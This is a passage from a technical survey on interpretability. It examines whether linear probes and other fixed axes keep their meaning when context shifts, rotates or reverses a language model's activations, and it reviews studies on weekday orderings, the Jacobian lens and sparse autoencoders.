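In B, the shift removes 250 of the 260 units of error, or 96%, but it predicts the differences between items less well than predicting the average for every item would. The score therefore uses Σ‖y − ȳ‖² as its baseline instead of the raw distance between contexts.

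The quarter turn in B and the reversal in C both require the third fit. The cosine between the old axis w and wQ distinguishes them. It is 0 in B and −1 in C, and it would be 1 if the axis had not moved.

The items determine only part of Q. In the example they vary along a single line, so changing the −1 in the quarter-turn matrix to 1 gives a reflection that fits just as well. For the same reason, we cannot tell from these four items whether the reversal in C is a half turn or a mirror image. Real experiments have a similar problem, because a few hundred items span only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. One remedy is to project the activations onto their leading *principal components*, the directions along which the training items vary most, keeping fewer components than items.

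The general linear map has the opposite problem. In 4,096 dimensions it has 16.8 million weights, so with fewer items than dimensions it can usually reproduce the training items exactly, even if the new activations are random numbers. *Ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, reduces this problem, and testing on held-out items measures how much remains. Holding out contexts is also useful. If several prompts give the same instruction in different words, a map fitted on some should work on the others.

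Even on held-out items, a general map can beat a rotation when the shape has not changed, because unlike a rotation, it can shrink directions that contain mostly noise. A useful control is to run the whole sequence between two paraphrases of the old context. If the general map has the same advantage there, the advantage is not evidence that the new context changed the shape.

### Whether the axis moved or the items did

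If the fits show that some items have reversed, this could have happened in two ways, both of which people call "rotation". The network may now encode the concept along the opposite direction, in which case the axis has moved and the old probe is wrong. Or the direction may mean the same thing as before, but the network now places these items at the other end of it. In that case, the probe still correctly measures what the network represents, even though its readings disagree with the truth.

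The affected items alone can't show whether the activation or the axis moved. If Q moves the activation h, its reading along w becomes (hQ)·w. This equals h·(wQᵀ), the reading we would get by leaving h in place and moving w the other way.

Unrelated control items can help show whether the axis moved or the items moved along it. Suppose the text of context C discusses only the four items in the example and gives no reason to resize a fifth item of size 5. If the fifth item's activation is now (−5, 0, 0), it has reversed with the other four, which suggests that the axis moved. If it is still (5, 0, 0), the axis has not moved and the four items have moved along it. With real activations, the researcher fits the map on the control items only and applies it to the affected items. If the map predicts the affected items' activations, all the items moved together. If the controls need at most a shift,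 but that shift does not predict the affected items' activations, the affected items moved on their own.

In the two long conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, general facts stayed on the same side of the factuality axis, while questions about the conversation's topic switched sides. This suggests that the topic questions moved along the axis, rather than the axis itself reversing. Gemma's answers on those topics changed too, as expected if it now represented different claims as factual.

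Two features of the experiment weaken this inference. First, Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general questions in the target conversations, so selection partly explains why general facts looked stable. It is unlikely to explain all of the stability, because they also report a fairly consistent pattern across layers from about a third of the way through the network. Second, the general science questions used as controls are far in topic from chakras. The network might encode factuality about chakras along a partly separate direction, which could have reversed while the direction for general facts stayed the same. Closer controls would be questions on the same topic that the conversation gives no reason to answer differently, such as which language the word "chakra" comes from.

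General facts also reversed under the opposite-day instruction. This result doesn't show whether the axis moved or the items did, because the instruction applies to every question and so leaves no unrelated ones as controls. It also can't be compared directly with the conversation results, because the probe used for the conversations was refitted with opposite-day prompts and so measures a different axis.

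Neither result measures a rotation, because the margin depends only on the component of the activations along the frozen direction w. Suppose the difference between a question's factual and non-factual activations contributes 4 to the margin before a conversation and −1 after it. If the difference kept its length, it must have turned. The angle would be arccos(−0.25), or about 104 degrees, if the difference originally pointed along w. But the margin would fall by the same amount if only the component along w had changed, without any rotation of the space. Measuring a rotation requires the full activations in both contexts, or at least a direction refitted in the new context and compared with the old one.

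### How context displaces concepts

Experiments on language models show several of these changes, though few run the whole sequence of fits. Shifts can be very large. *Context is King* (David and Fomin, July 2026 preprint) gave Gemma 4 31B an invented hierarchy of everyday nouns ("P is the parent of A and B") and asked 36 types of question about it. The type of question accounted for 97% of the variance in where the nouns' activations lay. After the arrangements were centred on a common point, their correlation with the average arrangement was 0.70. Subtracting the mean was therefore essential, but the nouns still strayed from their average positions by about three quarters of the typical distance between a parent and its child.

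In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) examined whether context does more than shift concepts. They recorded activations for about 1,000 words in 23 base models (models without instruction tuning) from six families. Each word appeared in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others that emphasised, for example, sensory properties or feelings. For each word, they computed the displacement, which is its activation in the new sentence minus its activation in the neutral one. A pure shift would give every word the same displacement, but the first principal component of the displacements explained only 7 to 15% of their variance.

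The displacements are less varied than that figure suggests, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, and here the average would be the shared shift. Hu and colleagues also report the mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction, which corresponds to typical angles of 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart, so the displacements have a substantial common part as well as a part specific to each word.

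Word-specific displacements do not rule out a single rotation either. In the four-item example, the displacements from A to B are (9, 1, 0), (8, 2, 0), (7, 3, 0) and (6, 4, 0). They all differ, but one quarter turn and one shift produce all four, so Hu and colleagues exclude only a pure shift.

The word-specific part has some structure. Displacements of concrete words deviated less from the average direction than those of abstract words, with rank correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. These correlations are modest, but some of the structure is shared between models. For example, Hu and colleagues predicted how context would displace a held-out word in Llama 3.1 8B by averaging the displacements of other words in Llama, weighted by how similar the words' displacements were in Qwen2.5 7B. With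 the average displacement subtracted, the predictions still pointed partly in the right direction, whereas predictions with shuffled weights did not. The same held for two other target models. The paper has probably passed peer review, since it carries the footer of the ICML 2026 proceedings and the conference's website lists nearly the same abstract under the title *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models*.

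Lepori, Johnston and colleagues directly compared rotations with general linear maps in an October 2026 preprint, *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*. They gave five base models lists of four words from one category, such as sports. For each list, they defined the displacement as the last word's activation after the other three words, minus its activation alone. They subtracted the average displacement over many lists from each displacement, then tried to predict what remained from the average of the four words' input embeddings. For this prediction they compared a rotation fitted by orthogonal Procrustes, a ridge regression, and a small nonlinear network.

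Held-out tests were essential because the training set for Gemma 2 2B had 864 lists, while a linear map between spaces of 2,304 dimensions has 5.3 million weights. Shuffling the four words also changed the displacement, with a cosine of at most about 0.6 between different orders. Lepori and colleagues treat this as the ceiling for any prediction that ignores order. Ridge regression reached more than 80% of the ceiling at most layers, far ahead of the rotation, and the nonlinear network did no better than ridge regression. Ridge regression still outperformed the rotation when the researchers held out whole categories. For categories such as "words that begin with b", ridge maps fitted on ordinary categories usually outperformed rotations fitted on the new categories themselves.

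This is good evidence that one linear map captures much of what the lists do to the last word, and that the map stretches some directions more than others. However, it does not rule out that activations in one context are a rotated copy of those in another, because the map outputs displacements. If the new activations were exactly xQ plus a shift, the displacements would be x(Q − I) plus a shift, where I is the identity matrix, and Q − I is generally not a rotation. For the quarter turn above, Q − I stretches the first two coordinates by √2 and sets the third to zero. A rotation between contexts would therefore usually produce displacements that a rotation fits badly. Testing whether contexts differ by a rotation would require fitting a map from the last word's activations in one context to its activations in another, whereas Lepori and colleagues fitted a map from averaged embeddings to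 displacements.

A change of shape can also be detected without fitting any map, by measuring something that shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling all preserve. Angles between successive steps are one such quantity. In the January 2026 preprint *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) treated the activations at successive words as points on a path. If vₖ is the step from word k to the next word, the curvature at that point is

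cₖ = arccos( vₖ₊₁·vₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) ),

which is 0 on a straight line. They gave Gemma 2 27B long sequences of words generated by walking at random between neighbouring squares of a 6 × 6 grid, with one word assigned to each square. They then measured the curvature over a short new walk. After a long context, the path through the middle layers was straighter than after a short one, and it occupied fewer dimensions. No single rotation of the whole path could have done this.

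The effect depended on the task. When the context was a series of questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals, adding examples straightened the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer, but not the path through the answers. In a set of riddles, the path through the answer became more curved. Hosseini and colleagues studied only Gemma 2. They did not intervene on the activations, so their results show that adding context can change the shape of a path, but not that this change improves the predictions.

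### Whether a new order can displace the weekdays

Weekdays are a useful test because models learn a strong circular arrangement of the seven days in training. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why such circles form in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, a peer-reviewed conference paper. Using months as their main example, they show that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and they prove that word embeddings trained on such statistics form a closed loop. The loop remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. This shows that the circle is robust to changes in the training data, but not whether it is robust to a prompt.

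Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, a peer-reviewed conference paper whose title stands for "in-context learning of representations", tested whether examples can rearrange words. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid or ring and fed Llama 3.1 8B long sequences in which each word came from a square next to the last, or pairs of neighbours on the ring. Nothing in the prompt described the layout. To track the result, they averaged the activations at each word's occurrences and computed the Dirichlet energy,

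E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours in the layout and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. (It would also fall if all the words collapsed to a point, so they repeated the analysis with standardised activations and got similar but noisier results.) With enough context, plots of the first two principal components came to resemble the grid or the ring. On the ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but nearly opposite each other at layer 26. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became accurate at choosing valid next words.

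When the weekdays were in a scrambled order, however, the first two principal components still showed the normal week, and the ring for the new order appeared in the third and fourth. The model nonetheless followed the new order well after enough context, so the structure with the most variance was not the one that determined its predictions.

Karkada and colleagues predict that a cyclic arrangement contains a large pair of components that go round once per cycle, a smaller pair that go round twice, and so on. Days three apart are neighbours in the pair that goes round the week twice, so a new order that advances three days at a time (Monday, Thursday, Sunday and so on) would appear as a ring in the lower components even without any examples. A random scramble would seldom have this pattern, but researchers can rule it out in the weekday plot by plotting the same components without the examples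 or by using several scrambles.

David and Fomin averaged over ten scrambles and stated the new order as a rule instead of giving examples. They read the activation at the last position of the prompt and averaged it over many questions about each day. After subtracting the mean over all seven days, they computed 1 minus the cosine for each of the 21 pairs. Their score is the rank correlation between these distances and the distances around the circle in a given order. Subtracting the mean was again essential, because without it the average cosine was 0.986 for neighbours in the new order and 0.979 for neighbours in the normal week, which are hard to tell apart.

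For Gemma 4 31B, the score was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the normal week; for Qwen3.5 27B, the scores were 0.67 and −0.01. Scrambled months gave similar results, with 0.81 for the new order in Gemma and 0.71 in Qwen. A control with the normal order in the prompt reversed the pattern of scores, so the same words had different geometries in the two contexts. The new arrangement was still a ring, but not a rotation of the old one, because days that had been neighbours were now far apart. When the prompt arranged the days in a hierarchy instead, the ring disappeared and the days grouped by their depth in the tree.

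The activation just before an answer may also reflect the answer itself. Days that are neighbours in the new order have overlapping sets of nearby answers, which could make their activations similar. The new order still scored higher than the normal week when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a story, but in Gemma the gap shrank from 0.90 to about 0.5. The coming answer may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. David and Fomin also report patching experiments in which the model's answers followed the new order.

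The two weekday results appear to conflict, but the designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Park, Lee and colleagues | David and Fomin |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt gives the new order | example sequences | a stated rule |
| Where the activation is read | at the weekday words | at the end of the prompt |
| Main models | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B |
| Test | which order the first two principal components show | which order the distances between days match |
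| Result | normal week first, new order in components 3 and 4 | new order dominant, normal week near zero |

The results agree where the designs overlap. When David and Fomin read Gemma's activations at the weekday word itself, they also found the normal weekday order, and the new order replaced it only towards the end of the sentence. In their tests, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.08 for the new order. Other small models gave mixed results. Qwen3.5 9B mostly kept the normal order for days (0.44, against 0.10 for the new one) but followed the new order for months (0.60 against 0.19).

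Either the position or the model could explain the difference, so the evidence doesn't show that rules override pretrained structure and examples don't. Separating these explanations would require giving one large model both kinds of prompt and reading its representations at both positions. There are also too few weekdays to complete the sequence of fits. Seven centred points span at most six dimensions, and if they span all six, a general linear map can send them to any new arrangement. Fitting all seven perfectly would therefore be no evidence that such a map relates the two contexts.

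## Keeping fixed axes: the case for them and how to fit them

When a frozen probe fails in a new context, another fixed axis may still work. In the four-item example, the first coordinate works in context A and fails in B, but the dot product with (1, 1, 0) is s in A and 10 + s in B, so it ranks the items correctly in both. Only the reversal in C rules out every fixed axis that works in A. A researcher should therefore look for a better fixed axis before abandoning the approach, and the way transformers process their own activations gives some reason to expect one.

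### What fixed weights imply

A trained network applies the same weights to every input. Each neuron in a feed-forward block, for example, first computes u·h + b, with the same u in every context. If the network stored "this noun is plural" along a different direction in each context, every later component that uses this fact would need weights for each of those directions, whereas one shared direction would require only one set. This favors a common form for information that many components use in many contexts. The argument is weaker for information that only one component uses, or that matters in only a few contexts, because separate directions would then require fewer extra weights.

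Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, a preprint, turn the argument into a theorem. They consider a fixed matrix W that the network applies to the residual stream, such as the output matrix that converts activations into scores for words. A feature f assigns a value to each context c. They call f *communicable* if several contexts share a value and there is one vector φ such that

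φᵀW h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where g turns the feature's value into a number. Writing w = Wᵀφ, this says that w·h(c) = g(f(c)). Two contexts with the same value of f must then have the same component along w, and can differ only at right angles to it. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the feature occupies a subspace that does not vary with context.

The proof is short because the definition already assumes most of the conclusion, namely a single linear readout that works in every context. A frozen probe is supposed to test whether such a readout exists. In contexts A and C, the definition would require w₁s = g(s) and −w₁s = g(s), so w₁ and g must both be zero. The definition also needs to exclude a constant g, since otherwise w = 0 would make every feature communicable. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to size in A and C, so it doesn't imply that size must have a fixed axis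 there.

Even where the theorem applies, it concerns the direction of the readout, not the direction in which activations differ. Suppose the presence of a concept adds (1, 5, 0) to the activation in one context and (1, −5, 0) in another. The value read out along w = (1, 0, 0) rises by 1 in both. But a researcher who estimates the concept direction in each context by a difference of means will get two directions with a cosine of −0.92, and may wrongly conclude that the concept has reversed and no fixed axis can work.

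Saurez and colleagues also propose that a word's own activation points along the direction of its concept, so the activation for "France" should help to recognise "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, they compared descriptions with the activations of the class names, after subtracting the average over class names. This picked the right country out of five 83% of the time and the right emotion out of six 52% of the time. Both figures are well above chance, but they come from the best-performing attention head for each task, which makes the method look better than it is. Saurez and colleagues suggest that the method's errors may involve features that have not settled into an invariant form, but this explanation could be given for any error, so no error could count against the theory.

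In their main test of the theorem, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the number embeddings formed a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. They infer that linear structure is required only when the component reading the activations is linear, though it can still arise when that component is nonlinear.

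That inference also weakens the case for fixed axes, because transformer feed-forward blocks read representations nonlinearly. Suppose two neurons with fixed weights compute max(0, h₁) and max(0, −h₁). Their sum is |h₁|, which equals s in both A and C. A network with fixed weights can therefore read size correctly from an axis that reverses.

### Attention and normalisation

Attention has one part that supports the fixed-weights argument and one that weakens it. The output of an attention head at position i is

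Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the activation at position j, M is a fixed matrix, and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. Whatever the head copies from a position, it copies through M, in every context. But the shares depend on the input. They come from scores of the form hᵢᵀB hⱼ, where B is another fixed matrix, and this score reads hⱼ along the direction Bᵀhᵢ. The direction depends on hᵢ, the activation at the position that is looking. If hᵢ changes sign, the head reads hⱼ the other way round.

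So an attention head can follow a reversal between contexts if the activation at the query position also reflects the context. A model can also use one head to read the first coordinate in A and another to read the second coordinate in B, with the attention shares determining which head contributes. Saurez and colleagues accept that features that work through this routing may not be invariant. But the set of directions that B can read stays fixed, and in most models it is a small part of the activation space.

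Normalisation is a smaller problem for fixed axes. After RMSNorm, the next layer receives w·h / ‖h‖ instead of w·h. Dividing by a positive length keeps the sign of a reading and leaves zero at zero, but it changes the size of other readings and can change their order, because activations differ in length. For example, the activations (2, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0) have first coordinates 2 and 3, which become 1 and 0.6 after division by their lengths, 2 and 5. A researcher who wants an axis that later layers could use in the same way should therefore fit the probe to the activation after normalisation.

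For any single input, one can treat the whole network as linear by fixing the attention shares, the normalising factors, and the factor by which each activation function scales its input at their computed values. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) does this with a "detached Jacobian", a matrix that reconstructs the model's output for that input but has to be recomputed for the next one. A network that read size correctly in A and C would be linear in each, with weights of (1, 0, 0) in A and (−1, 0, 0) in C.

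The fixed-weights argument is therefore a reason to try a fixed axis first, especially for information that many components use, but it can't replace testing the axis in the contexts where it will be used.

### Axes that the architecture favours

A second argument for fixed axes is the evidence that networks treat some directions differently from others. If the architecture causes this, those directions should be the same in every context, because the architecture is the same for every input.

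Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, traced some favoured directions to the activation function, the nonlinear step inside a layer. Common ones such as tanh act on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes special. Bird designed versions that apply tanh along other directions and trained small autoencoders with them, networks that compress and reconstruct images. To find where the activations clustered, Bird swept a cone through the plane spanned by each pair of chosen directions and recorded the fraction of activations inside the cone at each angle.

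In a representative network with 24 coordinates and 48 chosen directions, the fraction peaked at the chosen directions after training, but not before. Activations did not align with the ordinary coordinate axes when the activation function favoured other directions. The layer Bird measured had no activation function immediately before it, so the function can't have aligned the activations directly, and training must have done so. This is good evidence that the activation function's favoured directions cause the alignment, but it comes from small image networks. In a transformer, it applies most directly to the neurons inside feed-forward blocks, because no activation function acts on the residual stream.

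In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report favoured axes that are consistent across individual brains, across artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. If this holds up, it partly answers the objection that an axis is only a fact about one trained network. However, the source is a conference poster abstract without numbers, and consistency between networks doesn't show that an axis keeps its meaning between contexts.

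Nalagatla makes the strongest claim about the ordinary coordinates of transformers in *Bag of Dims*, a single-author paper from Amazon Web Services. Nalagatla treats the sign of each coordinate as its content and the magnitude as the model's confidence. To find the pattern for "animal", Nalagatla feeds every word in the vocabulary to the model on its own, takes 50 animal words, and keeps the coordinates whose signs best distinguish them from the rest of the vocabulary. A new word's score is the fraction of those coordinates that have the expected sign. Across 175 categories and four language models, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.975 to 0.993 on isolated words.

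Context weakens the pattern considerably. In running text, the average AUROC was 0.81, 0.72 and 0.86 in the three models for which Nalagatla reports it. Only about 58% of coordinates kept the sign they had for the isolated word, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores remained useful because the coordinates that flipped were mostly small ones that the category patterns don't use. Some of the change was appropriate, since for words with two senses, such as "bat", the category score was higher in the matching context in 77 to 80% of cases in three models, though in only 60% in the fourth.

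Nalagatla also reversed the signs of a category's coordinates while the model was running, keeping their magnitudes the same. This lowered the scores of the category's words, whereas reversing equally many random coordinates had almost no effect. But the intervention worked only near the output. The coordinates that represent a category at one layer also had almost no overlap with those at another, so an axis of this kind is fixed across contexts only within one layer.

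Reading information accurately from coordinate signs doesn't by itself show that the ordinary coordinates are special. If two vectors are at an angle θ, their projections onto a random direction have the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π. Vectors 60 degrees apart agree on about two thirds of their signs in a randomly rotated basis. With thousands of coordinates, the fraction of matching signs estimates the angle between two activations in almost any basis, so the relevant baseline is the same procedure after a random rotation.

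### Fitting one axis to many contexts

The simplest way to find an axis that works in several contexts is to train one probe on examples from all of them. The resulting axis can be badly wrong if the researcher ignores shifts between contexts. The table shows predictions from ordinary least squares fitted to A and B together, first with the original activations and sizes, and then after subtracting each context's mean activation and mean size.

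| Size s | A, means kept | B, means kept | A, means subtracted | B, means subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.54 | 1.77 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 2.38 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 3.62 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If we keep the means, the fitted direction is roughly (−0.15, 0.62, 0), which ranks the items in A backwards. The fit gives the first coordinate a negative weight to offset its value of 10 for every item in B. Subtracting the means changes the fitted direction to (1, 1, 0), and the predictions are then exact in both contexts.

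Subtracting context means has two drawbacks. It requires activations from each new context to estimate that context's mean, although these need no labels. It also removes real differences between contexts. For example, if every item in one context really were larger, the subtraction would erase that difference.

A balanced design has the same effect when you fit a direction by a difference of means. If every item appears in every context, each context's shift adds equally to every item's average and cancels when you subtract one average from another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) uses a similar method to find a direction for an unspoken idea, such as "China" in a question that only hints at the country. The method averages activations over prompts that imply the same idea through different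 clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracts the average over all ideas.

Adding contexts doesn't help if the concept always varies together with something else. Let T be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let R be 1 if the model is about to answer "true" and −1 if it is about to answer "false". Suppose the activation is (T, 3R). In ordinary contexts R equals T, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 read truth perfectly. Of these, the weights with the smallest sum of squares are (0.1, 0.3). If the model is then told to lie, R becomes −T and the reading becomes 0.1T − 0.9T = −0.8T, so its sign is wrong even though the truth coordinate has not changed.

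Adding contexts in which the model answers falsely solves this case, because the weights must then also satisfy w₁ − 3w₂ = 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both equations. The training contexts should therefore include every combination of the concept and the model's behaviour. This separates only the influences that someone thought to vary. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to their training set, but these did not prevent reversals in longer conversations.

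Numbers are a good test of multi-context fitting because their true values are known exactly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted linear probes that predict the logarithm of a number from the activation at its last token. In Mistral 7B, a probe fitted on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, with an R² of 0.56. A probe fitted on scientific notation had an R² of only 0.34 on decimals. But a probe fitted on both notations found a single axis that worked for both, with an R² above 0.998 on held-out examples and a median relative error of about 2.3%.

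The frozen-probe test should therefore include one more probe, trained on the old and new contexts together. If it does as well in each context as a probe fitted there alone, a fixed axis is still adequate for those contexts, though the network may represent the concept differently in each. In the four-item example, (1, 1, 0) works in A and B because it adds two coordinates that the network uses separately, and there is no reason to expect it to work in a fourth context that used the third coordinate. To test whether the axis generalises, the researcher should leave out one whole context at a time, fit on the rest and test on the one left out.

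Performance was much worse on real text. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on scientific papers and tested it on held-out papers, R² was 0.51 and the median relative error was 19%. Half of the probe's estimates were therefore within 19% of the true value, but the low R² implies much larger errors among the rest. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces. If so, training on more papers would not fix the problem, but they have not tested this explanation.

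A high R² also doesn't guarantee useful precision, because it measures errors relative to the spread of the data. In the controlled examples, the predicted magnitudes were less reliable for deciding which of two numbers was larger once the numbers were within a factor of two, and no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%. The models, which all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, were right only 50 to 70% of the time when asked directly which number was larger, so they did not make good use of the information that the probes could extract.

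If contexts conflict, the fitting method determines which ones the axis fits. With A, B and C pooled and the means subtracted, least squares gives (0, 1, 0), which predicts size exactly in B but gives a constant value in A and C. Reporting the error in the worst context reveals this failure. In this example, no choice of weights does better in the worst context than predicting the average size for every item, which is a clear sign to stop looking for a fixed axis.

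### Averaging effects with the Jacobian lens

Instead of fitting labels, one can fit an axis to what the activation does to the model's output, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues do this for every word in the vocabulary at once. They begin with the Jacobian, which gives the change in each coordinate of the final layer for a small change in each coordinate of an earlier activation. The Jacobian for one prompt combines the general tendency of an activation to make the model say a word with the particular use the prompt makes of it. To isolate the general tendency, they take the average

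J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t in each prompt, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Later positions count because an activation may affect a word that the model says much later. This gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying it by the model's output matrix W_U gives one row per word, and each row is a fixed axis for that word. To read an activation h, they compute Jh, apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and list the words with the highest scores. They call this the *Jacobian lens*.

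The logit lens, an older method, applies the output matrix directly to earlier layers, which is the same as using the identity matrix as J. The tuned lens, also older, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues compared both with the Jacobian lens on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate idea. The Jacobian lens recovered the idea most reliably on every set, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the next word. The tuned lens tended to produce the final answer from early layers onwards and miss the intermediate steps.

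The best evidence that the axes do not depend on the prompt comes from swap experiments. To replace "France" with "China", Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each word's axis the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the component orthogonal to both axes unchanged. They then make the same exchange in prompts that ask for the country's capital, language or continent. If the axes mean the same thing in every prompt, the model should answer with China's capital, language and continent.

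Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the new answer became the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. In a separate set of 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, it succeeded in 70% of trials in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These results are evidence for axes that many parts of the model share, but the swap failed too often for us to assume that every word has one. Failures were concentrated where the original word's axis was only weakly present, so a user can check how strongly an axis is present before relying on it.

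The lens also misses much of what the model is doing. The roughly 25 word axes active at one time account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage with a question or instruction, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" only in the activations for the question or instruction. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but when told to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The swap evidently left some information about the original language intact, either in another form or in the activations for the passage. Similarly, when the model wrapped text at the right line length, no numbers appeared in the lens, although they did when someone asked for the length. The model may therefore be using a concept even when the lens gives a low reading for it.

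Averaging can also cancel effects that are strong in every context. Suppose a network outputs the sizes in the four-item example correctly in all three contexts. Its output rises along (1, 0, 0) in A, (0, 1, 0) in B and (−1, 0, 0) in C, so the average direction is (0, 1/3, 0). Reading along this average gives s/3 in B and 0 for every item in A and C. Changing the mixture of contexts doesn't help. If 80% of prompts were like A and 20% like C, the average would be (0.6, 0, 0), which points the right way in A and the opposite way in C.

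A simple check is to divide the squared length of the average direction by the average squared length of the individual directions. The result is 1 if the direction is the same in every context, and 1/K for K contexts whose directions are perpendicular and equally long. In the example it is 1/9, below the 1/3 for three perpendicular directions, so some of the directions must oppose each other. With thousands of prompts the ratio can be small whether the directions are perpendicular or opposed, so it is more informative to group the prompts by type before averaging.

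Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold when they vary the number of contexts or keep the attention shares fixed. However, the lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. They do not know whether these layers lack the relevant content or hold it in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't detect. The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words.

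The study has not gone through ordinary peer review. Anthropic published it on its own research site, along with *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for which it invited outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Gurnee and colleagues ran the main experiments on Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect, but they released code for open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model but does not replicate the main results.

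### Sparse autoencoders and features that keep their meaning

Probes require someone to choose the concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large set of fixed axes from unlabelled activations. In one common version, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to h. The list z is usually much longer than h, and each entry is a *feature*. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. A researcher names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, then uses the same name wherever the feature is active.

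Training does not enforce that last step. In the four-item example, three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) can reconstruct every activation exactly, with at most two active at a time. A researcher who saw only context A would name the (1, 0, 0) feature "size". In B, however, that feature has the value 10 for every item, and the (0, 1, 0) feature represents size. In C, the (−1, 0, 0) feature does. The autoencoder handles the reversal by using a different feature, so the researcher needs to know which feature represents size in each context.

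Saurez and colleagues provide some evidence that features recur across contexts. They trained sparse autoencoders on descriptions that never name the class, such as an animal's characteristics, and then gave them the class name. Of the 32 features most active for the name, 15 (for mammals) to 25 (for reptiles) were also among the 32 most common for the descriptions. Some of this overlap may come from features that respond to any animal.

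A single feature can be a poor detector of a concept even when the concept is easy to read from the representation. Nalagatla compared sign patterns with a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B, using isolated words. The best single feature for each category had an average AUROC of 0.82, against 0.95 for the sign patterns. Combining 20 features with a trained classifier raised the autoencoder's average to 0.96. Testing on isolated words puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage because it was trained on running text, but the improvement from combining features is a reason to test groups of them before concluding that a concept is absent.

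A standard sparse autoencoder is trained on each position separately, as though the features there were independent of those at earlier positions and their statistics stayed the same throughout a text. The preprint *Priors in Time* (Lubana et al., 2025) reports that language model activations violate both assumptions. Much of an activation can be predicted from earlier ones, and the number of dimensions that activations occupy grows as the text goes on.

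Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

hₜ = pₜ + nₜ,

where pₜ is what earlier activations predict and nₜ is what is new at position t. The predictable part tends to contain slowly changing information, such as the topic or the current event in a story, and the new part contains what the latest word contributes. According to Lubana and colleagues, this separation tracks event boundaries and sentences that force a reader to revise an earlier interpretation better than standard sparse autoencoders do.

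The method is related to subtracting context means, but it estimates what to subtract at every position, so it doesn't need marked context boundaries. In context B, the first coordinate is always 10, so after a few items a predictor can assign that value to pₜ and leave the variation in size in nₜ. The reversal in C would remain. After subtracting the average of −2.5, the largest item is at −1.5 and the smallest at 1.5, so an axis fitted on nₜ in A would rank C's items backwards.

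## Reading relations instead of positions: reference items and rank order

Because of the reversal in context C of the four-item example, no fixed axis that works in context A also works in C, but the distances between items don't change. Two items of sizes s and t are |s − t| apart in A, B and C, so a reading that depends only on these distances is the same in every context. One such reading compares each item with a few chosen reference items. A less demanding one keeps only the order of the items.

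### Describing an activation by its similarities

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, replaced each activation with a list of its similarities to chosen *reference items*, which they call anchors. If h(x) is the activation for item x and a₁, …, aₘ are the reference items, the new representation is

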